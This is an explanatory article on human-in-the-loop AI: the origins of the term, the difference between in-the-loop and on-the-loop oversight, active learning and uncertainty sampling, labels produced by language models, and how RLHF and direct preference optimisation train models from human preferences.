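# Human-in-the-loop systems: what the term means, how people train and supervise AI, and their use in mining and other sectors

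## What does "human in the loop" mean?

In a human-in-the-loop system, people's input is part of how an AI model learns or acts. Engineers had the phrase long before it was used in machine learning, and it is now applied to image labelling, autopilots, armed drones, hiring software and chatbots. Companies and regulators often use it to reassure people, but how reassuring it should be depends on what the person in the loop does, which varies widely from case to case.

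A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During *training*, a computer goes through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's answers fit them. Each example often has a *label*, the answer a person recorded as correct, such as "crack" or "no crack" for a photograph of a pipe. Given a new photograph, the trained model produces an *output*, which here is also "crack" or "no crack". Other models produce scores, rankings, text or commands to a machine. *Deployment* begins when an organisation starts using the model on real cases.

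The idea of a loop is older than the term "human in the loop". A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature it will measure next. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes AI-based automation in the same way: sensors record the surroundings, an algorithm uses the data to train a model or get a result from one, and the result becomes a command that changes the surroundings. A person involved at any of these stages is, in some sense, a human in the loop.

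### Where the phrase comes from

The engineering version owes much to remote-controlled machines. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked in the 1970s on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control such vehicles at different degrees of automation. To take a nut off a bolt on the seabed, an operator on the surface can steer every movement of the arm with a joystick, or can order the arm's computer to unscrew the nut, watch it work, and take over if it gets stuck. Sheridan called the second method *supervisory control*. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes his definition, in which the operator programs the computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop with the task.

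The computer runs an inner loop between the arm's sensors and its motors, and the person belongs to an outer loop. Theis and colleagues note that supervising takes the operator out of the inner loop, sometimes for moments and sometimes for much longer. A supervisor was therefore in one loop and out of the other from the start, which may be part of why later writers could apply the same phrase to such different jobs. Rahwan also counts modelling and simulation among the term's sources. In that field, the term means that a live person takes part in the simulated run, as a pilot does in a flight simulator, and does not imply that anyone is supervising for safety.

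In aviation the worry was largely about awareness. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the "human in the loop" metaphor, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that when Endsley and Kiris wrote about poor "out-of-the-loop" performance in 1995, they mainly had an *information* loop in mind, where being out of the loop means losing track of what is going on. A person in a *control* loop changes what the machine does. The crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 shows that someone can be in the control loop but not the information loop. According to the accident report, as retold in Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014), the pilot had disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft lost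 height and then speed, and struck the seawall. The pilot was in the control loop, steering by hand, but didn't know that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling airspeed.

Writers on weapons cared more about who gives the order to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon can do both itself under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. A US Defense Department directive of the same year used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for its equivalent of the on-the-loop weapon (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but their supervision was too limited to matter. It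 believed that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, but reported doubts about how well people could supervise simpler systems already in use. One was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which the organisation classed as automatic rather than fully autonomous. The analyst Peter Singer said that people had half a second to override it.

People in machine learning then extended the phrase to work that involves no machine to steer. Rahwan counts workers who label training data as a simple form of human in the loop, along with anyone who helps improve a filter by marking an email as spam. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, review ways of bringing people into every step of a model's life cycle. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop further, to requirements, design, operations and governance,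 which makes the term so broad that it is hard to think of a system it would exclude.

These traditions now apply to a single person, the user of an AI agent. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and often asking its user for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this user has to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does, and that developers may use the same person's responses to train the next model.

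Often, though, different people do these jobs, and then the shared phrase is misleading. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) opens with two examples. One is an annotator who labels the examples that a learning system is most uncertain about (active learning, explained in the next section). The other is a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Computer scientists call both of them humans in the loop, even though the annotator never sees an applicant and the manager may never have changed a recommendation.

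Wilson and colleagues propose, roughly, giving up the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. A control loop returns to where it began, but a system that decides on loans or job applications takes in information from many places and does not routinely send its decisions back to them, so in their view there is no loop for anyone to be in. They accept that repeated human feedback during learning forms a loop, but add that nobody designed such loops to provide oversight. They use the term *humanwashing*, modelled on *greenwashing*, for language that uses a vague human presence to make a product look safe. They advise readers who meet the phrase "human in the loop" to ask first whether it refers to training or to decision-making. That is a good first question because it distinguishes an annotator from a manager, but it is less useful for distinguishing a manager who must sign every rejection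 letter from one who can recall a letter before it goes out.

### Needed for the output, or able to correct it

Baum and Laux try to draw that line by asking what the person's contribution causes, rather than where the person sits relative to a loop. They consider only systems in operation, which excludes annotators' work during training.

A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces its outputs by default, meaning when nobody outside it steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override an output or the process itself. The in-the-loop role has been called *constitutive* and the on-the-loop role *corrective*.

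*Levels of automation*, a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, rank how much a computer does and how much it leaves to a person, and they show where one role turns into the other. In the nine-step version that Sheridan printed in 2014, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it suggests many ways to do the task, at level 3 it puts them in order of priority, and at level 4 it suggests only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 7 it acts and has to inform the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 it acts and ignores the person.

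Level 6 is only one step above level 5 on the scale, but if the supervisor leaves the desk for twenty minutes, the work stops at level 5 and all of it goes through at level 6. Baum and Laux see this as a change in kind, from a gate to a switch, which the scale presents as a change in amount. Sheridan's view was that staying in the loop or becoming a supervisor is "not a binary choice", only a matter of which level to use. I do not think the two views conflict, since a machine can take over more or less of the work, while any one decision either needs a person's consent or doesn't.

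Corrections from on the loop can come at three different times:

- *During operation* (synchronous). An operator watches the system and can step in before an output takes effect.
- *At later review* (asynchronous). Someone reads the logs each day or week. The decisions in them have already had their effect, so the reviewer can only change what the system does next, for instance by adjusting its settings or having engineers retrain it.
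- *By limits set beforehand* (anticipatory). A person fixes what the system may do before it runs, and does not watch individual decisions.

Review can count as synchronous however long it delays a decision. Baum and Laux include cases where an organisation releases decisions only after someone has reviewed the whole batch, because the reviewer can still catch a single decision in time. This example fits their own definitions a little awkwardly, because a reviewer who must release the batch before it can go out looks like a gate. The example would fit better if the batch went out on schedule unless someone pulled a case.

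Limits set beforehand raise a different problem, because every design choice constrains what a system will later do, and it would be odd to call every designer a human on the loop. They therefore require that the system already be in service, that the limits concern a particular use of it, and that the person can observe its behavior and revise the limits, since a choice nobody can revisit is just part of the design. They suggest that this kind of control may stay workable for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow, but this is still a conjecture, as they leave the full argument for later work.

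Only correction during operation can change an individual decision. A supervisor who steps in becomes necessary for that one output, so being in the loop and being on the loop can feel identical to the supervisor. The roles differ for the outputs the supervisor leaves unchanged, each of which needs the supervisor's involvement only if the supervisor is in the loop.

Baum and Laux treat how the person arrives at a judgment as a separate question. In what they call *complementary* intelligence, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the AI. For example, a judge who reads a computer's estimate of reoffending risk also has the case file and legal reasoning to go on. Intelligence is *hybrid* when the person could not have formed the same judgment alone, as when a surgeon sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality display that lays scans and AI classifications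 over the patient's body. Both the judge and the surgeon are in the loop, because the sentence and the operation can't happen without them.

The same contrast exists for humans on the loop, where its consequences are more worrying. An operator who oversees warehouse robots from camera feeds can judge independently whether something has gone wrong. But a clinician who has long worked with an intensive-care warning system may have come to see danger in the patients the system would flag. This clinician can still override the system, but is a weaker check on it because the two may well miss the same patients. The distinction is a matter of degree, and one would have to measure how independent a particular supervisor's judgment is.

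### One driver, several roles

Whether a person is in or on the loop always depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux show this with the example of a partly automated car.

The car asks the driver for confirmation before it changes lanes and stays in its lane without it, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car also picks its own route around traffic and follows it unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is on the loop for routing and can correct the car as it drives. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, so a driver who just sits there while the car brakes is not meaningfully on the loop. But a driver who can adjust the braking beforehand, for example by setting the distance at which it triggers, has an anticipatory on-the-loop role.

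The driver therefore has three different relations to the car within a single trip. The driver is also in the loop for a fourth decision, the destination, because the car cannot choose it alone. A manufacturer's claim that the car "has a human in the loop" is true of lane changes but false of braking. Similarly, the hiring manager is on the loop if rejections go out automatically unless the manager objects, but in the loop if each rejection needs the manager's signature, even if the software and the manager's habits are the same in both cases.

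### Why a compulsory click is not oversight

Suppose software drafts decisions on benefit claims, and a clerk has to click "approve" before any of them takes effect. The clerk approves every draft within a second or two without reading it. By the definition above, the clerk is still in the loop, because no claimant gets a decision without that click. But a device that pressed the button every two seconds would let through the same mistakes.

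To explain what is missing, Baum and Laux separately define a *human overseer* as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. The clerk meets almost none of these conditions. The clerk is necessary only because the process waits for a click, and that click could be a yes every time. Baum and Laux concede that the word "substantially" is a weakness in their definition, because there is no agreed standard for how much risk reduction is enough.

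The opposite case is someone who watches an automatic process closely, understands it, and finds no reason to act for a month. This person caused none of the month's outputs but may still have been an excellent overseer, because they would have stopped a bad output. The system's logs can look the same as if the person had paid no attention.

A more contentious claim is that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. A conscientious clerk who reads each draft and refuses the bad ones seems to oversee the software while also deciding which drafts go through. Baum and Laux would say that this clerk holds two roles, one as a working part of the process and one as a critic outside it. I think separating the roles is useful in practice, because a clerk whose job is to keep claims moving has a reason to approve them. The clerk is also susceptible to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much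 on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe something similar among users of AI agents, who face repeated permission requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Where an organisation cannot spare a second person for each decision, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software flag where the clerk's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

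Their proposal is conceptual, and they deliberately did not run an experiment or survey how other people use the words. Other papers have begun to adopt the proposal, including *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), but most published work still uses the looser vocabulary.

For that reason, the next two sections, on training, use "human in the loop" in its broad and usual machine-learning sense, to mean any arrangement in which people's input is part of how a system learns or acts. In the later sections, on deployed systems, "in the loop" strictly means that the system produces no output without a person's contribution, and "on the loop" means that it acts by default but a person can prevent, change or override what it does. (The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines define these terms differently.) An *approval gate* is a point at which a system must wait for someone's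 consent. A *supervisor* is anyone whose job is to monitor, approve or correct a system's outputs, whether or not they are able to do it well. *Human oversight* means only supervision by people who are prepared and able to detect problems and intervene in ways that reduce risk.

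## How do people label data, and how does a model choose what to ask?

Annotators seldom label all the data in one pass. A project team writes instructions, annotators label some data, and the team checks the labels and trains a model on them. The team then uses the model's results on new examples to help decide whether to label another batch. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used this cycle to build a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, for German TikTok comments. It had to separate hostility towards immigrants from everything else, including criticism of immigration policy.

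In a pilot, annotators answered one overall question about each comment, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.175 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then rewrote the instructions to split the question in two. Annotators first decide whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy and, if it does, whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes.

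Eight German speakers from a crowdwork site took a 50-comment test, and the team kept six. All six labelled another 200 comments, three people labelled each of the next 950, and one person labelled each of the last 3,800. This compromise is common because repeated labels show how reliable the annotators are, but they also use money that could pay for labelling new comments.

Hostility labels are hard to check because there are no agreed correct answers to compare them with. *AltRA-Test* (2026) explains that the usual substitute is to measure agreement. If people who work independently agree well above chance, the task is probably well defined and the labels are more than noise. Agreement among the TikTok annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like kappa) of 0.49 on the 200 comments and 0.43 on the 950. An outside expert also relabelled 120 comments without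 seeing the crowd's answers and matched the majority on 88.3% of them. The 1,200 comments with several labels became the *gold set*, which the team kept out of the training labels and used to evaluate the classifier.

Training began with 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, the software picked 50 more, added their labels and retrained the classifier from scratch, bringing the total to 530. The number of rounds was chosen for the experiment. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language software. Of the 33 recent projects in the survey, 39% stopped labelling when the budget ran out, and 30% stopped based on a test on a gold set.

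### Who controls the learning?

In the TikTok cycle, the software chose the comments and the annotators only labeled them. Other projects give people more control. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by who controls the learning process.

In *active learning* the system does. It selects the examples and people supply the labels, as with the batches of 50 comments.

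In *interactive machine learning*, control passes back and forth between the user and the model. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) traces one version to a system for dividing images into regions, which works in a cycle of training, evaluation and refinement. The user looks at the regions the model has drawn, corrects the mistakes they think are worth fixing, and looks again after the model has retrained. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues also count learning from human feedback on a chatbot's answers as interactive machine learning. The next section covers that method.

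In *machine teaching*, a subject expert directs the model's training and needs no training in machine learning. Suppose a lawyer wants a model that finds early-termination clauses in contracts. She might first teach it to recognise any clause about ending a contract, then dates and notice periods. She would choose examples for each lesson, including clauses that look right but aren't. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) compares this with programming, where people also break a large problem into parts they can build and fix separately.

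Some systems combine these arrangements. *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (2022) describes one in which active learning sorts the unlabelled examples and a human teacher picks from the sorted list. Giving experts more control doesn't always produce a better model. In the breast cancer project, a pathologist corrected 19 images in which a model had coloured the different kinds of tissue, and the corrections helped produce a better model for that task. The same pathologist then marked the areas a second model should concentrate on when predicting the cancer's genetic subtype, but its predictions did not improve. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues suggest that some problems in such complex fields are hard for experts too.

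### Three ways to score uncertainty

An active learner needs a rule for choosing the next example to label. The most common is *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the examples whose labels the current model predicts with the least confidence. It was also the main choice in the projects that Romberg and colleagues surveyed. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) lists three standard scores, all based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels. Here, p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ is the second highest.

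- *Least confidence* is 1 − p₁. The learner picks the example with the highest value.
- *Margin* is p₁ − p₂. The learner picks the example with the lowest value, where the top two labels are nearly tied.
- *Entropy* is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. To compute it, multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. The learner picks the highest value.

Suppose a model sorts photographs of pipes into "crack", "corrosion" and "no damage". It gives photograph A probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and photograph B probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

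| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.22 ≈ 1.23 | 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.52 ≈ 1.57 | B |

For photograph A, the model gives "no damage" a very low probability and the other two labels nearly equal ones. Margin favors near-ties like this. For photograph B, all three labels remain plausible, so the entropy is close to its maximum for three labels, about 1.58, which occurs when all three are equally likely. Least confidence uses only the top probability. Margin uses the top two, so with many possible labels it ignores most of the model's probabilities, as Ko (2016) points out in the lecture *Active Learning*. With only two labels, the three scores always rank examples in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

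### The best case: 1,000 points, 10 labels

Suppose 1,000 points lie on a line, every point to the left of an unknown threshold is negative, every point to the right is positive, and annotators never make mistakes. The learner first asks about a point in the middle. If it is positive, so is everything to its right, and the threshold must lie in the left half. The learner then asks about the middle of that half, and keeps halving the range in this way. The threshold could be in 1,001 places, counting both ends, and each answer rules out about half of those that remain. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so about 10 labels are enough to determine the labels of all 1,000 points.

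Random selection needs far more labels. To be certain of every point, the learner needs labels for the two points closest to the threshold, one on each side, and in a random order it labels about 667 points on average before it has both. The advantage grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, notes that this kind of search needs about 20 labels to reach an accuracy that would take ordinary training a million.

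The learner loses most of the advantage if the positives are five neighbouring points somewhere in the middle of the line, with negatives on both sides. Halving no longer works, because a negative answer does not show which side the positives are on. Even with evenly spaced questions, the learner may need about 200 labels to find one of them. But if an expert points to one positive, two halving searches find both ends of the group in about 20 labels. This is a good argument for machine teaching when positives are rare, since people can often supply an example that a model would take a long time to find.

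### Why real tasks save less

The halving search depends on every answer being right. If an annotator mislabels the first point, the learner discards the half that contains the threshold, and no later question can recover it. Labeling errors are also likely to be most common where an active learner asks most of its questions, because people often find cases near a boundary hard.

Dasgupta gives a limit on how much labeling active learning can save when the data is imperfect. Let ν be the error rate of the best rule the model could learn, and ε the extra error that a project is willing to accept. Leaving out constants, when ε is small compared with ν, ordinary training needs labels in proportion to ν/ε², and on the hardest data every active learner needs at least ν²/ε². The second figure is ν times the first, so if the best rule gets 10% of cases wrong, active learning might need a tenth of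 the labels. That would still be a large saving, but far smaller than going from a million labels to 20. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that allow for unreliable annotators do better than methods that only look for informative examples.

A second difficulty is that the labelled examples stop resembling the data. Dasgupta shows this with four groups of points on a line, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data from left to right. The far-left group is negative and the far-right group is positive. The small group next to the negatives is all positive, while the other small group is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. A few random labels will probably all come from the two large groups, so the model's first boundary falls between them, inside the mixed group. Uncertainty sampling then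 keeps selecting the points nearest that boundary. It never selects the small positive group, because the model classifies that group as negative with high confidence. The model ends up with 5% error however many more labels it requests, when a boundary further left would have given 2.5%. One remedy is to keep track of every boundary that still fits the labels reasonably well and to request labels for points that those boundaries classify differently.

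Zhang and colleagues describe several more practical problems. The most uncertain example may be an outlier, such as a garbled comment or a photograph of someone's thumb, whose label teaches the model little about other examples. Some methods therefore select examples that resemble many others. At the start, the model has seen too few labels for its uncertainty to be reliable, so it can make sense to begin with a representative sample and use uncertainty later. Because retraining after every label is slow, projects usually select examples in batches. The 50 most uncertain comments may be 50 versions of the same joke, so many methods also require variety within a batch.

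### Does it beat picking at random?

Random selection needs no design and keeps the sample representative, so it is a natural baseline. Hakimi and colleagues tested four selection methods, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, with four classifiers and ten repeated runs. They concluded that no method reliably beat random selection.

Their scores favour active learning slightly more than that suggests. They used macro-F1, an average over the two categories that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. With 530 human labels, entropy selection scored between 0.704 and 0.714 on three of the classifiers, against 0.690 to 0.702 for random selection. On the fourth, it scored 0.703 against 0.677. Averaged over the rounds, entropy had the highest score in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and label source, but by a small margin (0.658 against 0.647 with human labels,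 for example). The gain looks real but small, and a team would have to decide whether it justifies the added complexity.

The set-up also made it harder for active learning to show an advantage. A language model had already cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, which left much less irrelevant material for a selection method to avoid. The software revealed existing labels on request, whereas live annotators might change their standards from one round to the next.

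Other results are mixed. For training models to summarise text, *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that the advantage of active learning shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. In one set-up, random selection needed 1,600 examples to reach 90% of the performance achieved with the full dataset, fewer than any other method. Careful selection helped most with about 150 examples. By contrast, *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) reports that on one standard tabular dataset, most of the informed methods stayed ahead of random selection even with more labelled examples. But on a collection of newsgroup posts, entropy and random selection were both among the weaker methods, so the choice of method can matter as much as the decision to use active learning.

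Published estimates of labeling savings may also be too high. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out that studies almost never count the labels needed to evaluate the model, which also cost money. It also cites a finding that reported results for random selection differ by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings. A selection method can therefore look good because it was compared with a single unlucky random run.

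Practitioners are more positive. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, respondents considered active learning effective in 67% of their recent projects, and 28 of 33 would use it again. However, the survey team had emailed hundreds of people who had published on active learning, and a respondent who ran a project once usually cannot know how well random selection would have worked.

### When annotators disagree

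A model usually trains on one label per example, so when several people label the same example, someone has to combine their answers, usually by majority vote. A comment that two of three annotators found hostile then gets the same label as one that all three found hostile. This discards how close the vote was and who dissented. Who dissented matters if the dissenters share a background or knowledge that the others lack.

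Some disagreement comes from bad instructions, as the pilot with a single question showed, but some remains however good the instructions are. The TikTok annotators agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). One commenter wrote, roughly, that we take people as they are and not as they should be, and added *Leitkultur*, a loaded word for a dominant national culture, with an emoji that suggested sarcasm. The writer might have been mocking the demand that immigrants assimilate, or mocking tolerance. Classifiers trained on human labels and on machine labels all assigned the comment the same reading with high confidence, which differed from the reading in the gold set.

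A *soft label* records the split among annotators as a probability. One simple version first assumes that every rate of "hostile" answers is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the votes. Three "hostile" votes out of three give (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, and two out of three give 0.6. Another version, named after Dawid and Skene, also estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. When Hakimi and colleagues evaluated their classifiers against both kinds of soft label, the ranking of human against machine supervision stayed the same for each classifier, so their main result did not depend on the majority vote.

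Soft labels can only reflect the opinions of the people who were asked. All six annotators lived in Germany and most were white, and the team acknowledges that a more diverse panel might have labelled the contested topics differently. Later researchers often can't check for this because, as *AltRA-Test* notes, many datasets leave out who gave which label.

### Labels from language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can label data using the same instructions as a human annotator, for far less money. Human labelling of the 5,000 comments cost $416. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, plus about $6 for the earlier filtering.

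With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. Training on 24,774 machine labels gave higher scores than training on the human labels for three of the four classifiers (0.771 against 0.726 for one of them) and a lower score for the fourth (0.718 against 0.740), so much of the benefit came from the larger number of labels. The two-question instructions helped GPT-5.2 as well as the human labelers. With 3,800 labels, these instructions raised the score by 0.018 to 0.050 compared with a single question, but most of that difference disappeared with the full set.

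The machine labels also had faults. Every model and prompt the team tried over-flagged comments about border control, at rates 45 to 63 percentage points above those of the human annotators. Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11 to 30% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2 to 14% with human labels. This is a problem for any organisation that plans to send only low-confidence cases to a person, because high-confidence errors would not be reviewed. A later section examines this arrangement.

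A model can also get the overall rate right while mislabelling many individual items. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested Zephyr, a small open model, on 500 tweets, of which 43% were hateful. Zephyr also labelled exactly 43% as hateful, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, about 68 mistakes in each direction. Anyone who checked only the overall rate would have missed these errors. Larger models should make fewer of them, but counting errors separately for each category exposes them and is easy enough to do for any model.

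When researchers draw conclusions from labels, even a modest error rate can lead to many wrong ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often because they missed a real effect. Those models are now at least a year old, and current ones may do better. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed well, so high human agreement is not a reason to skip checking the model's labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, researchers found an effect that wasn't there about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. However, small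 human samples miss many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%.

People may no longer need to produce most of the training labels for a task like the TikTok one. They still have to define "hostile" clearly in writing and label a gold set. Without the gold set, nobody would have known about the border-control comments. When the crowd labelled its 5,000 comments from scratch, it confirmed only 61% of those that GPT-5.2 had marked as anti-immigrant. People can also test whether a model is fit to replace an annotator. The procedure in *AltRA-Test* repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label and compares agreement with and without the swap.

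For any of these checks to work, annotators should answer before they see the model's answer. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a language model's suggested label worked no faster but felt more confident, and tended to defer to the suggestion. Its own method shows reviewers two conflicting machine outputs instead of one, so they cannot simply accept what they see.

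## How do preferences, demonstrations and corrections train a model?

Labels suit questions that have one right answer. A chatbot asked for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal could write thousands of acceptable stories, some better than others. Such open-ended requests are common. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's language models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering.

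Annotators usually find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to write an ideal story or give each one a mark out of ten. Writing is slow, and many people can recognise a good story without being able to write one. Marks are hard to compare because one person's seven may be another's five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots. People found comparisons easier to give than scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define in a formula.

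### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The model tries something, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts to get higher rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but there was no score for backflips, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to supply the reward. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

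Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as they carried it out, has three stages:

1. *Imitate good answers.* A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. *Fit a reward model.* For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine yields 36. A *reward model* learned from these pairs to give every answer a single score that predicts which one people would prefer.
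3. *Train against the reward model.* The main model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything at this stage.

The link between scores and choices in the second stage is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

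P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person picks B. Picking B pulls the two scores together almost three times as hard as picking A pushes them apart. When 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest with a gap of about 1, so the gap reflects how divided the raters are.

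The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A single score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' own answers had an average score of zero.

The formula also gives too much weight to accidental clicks. With a gap of 10, it assigns almost no probability to a rater choosing the worse clip, so a single misclick produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers that loss to about 3. They also tried a form of active learning, in which raters saw the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

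A reward model can hardly be more consistent than its raters. The contractors who compared outputs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The models had therefore learned something more general than the tastes of particular people, but they still predicted more than a quarter of the choices wrongly.

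### Limiting how far the model moves

In the third stage, the main model could in principle change into anything that scores well. Ouyang and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty, so that training maximised

score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer),

where the old probability comes from the model at the end of the first stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that raters compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer to everything.

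Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Training without a separate reward model

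RLHF requires a team to train several large models and to generate new answers throughout the third stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that, for any reward and any β, the best model under the penalty has an exact formula. It gives each answer its old probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. They then solved this formula for the reward:

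reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is very hard to compute because it involves every possible answer, but it is the same for any two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the term cancels, leaving just the language model's probabilities before and after training. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts these probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself until the formula predicts the raters' choices.

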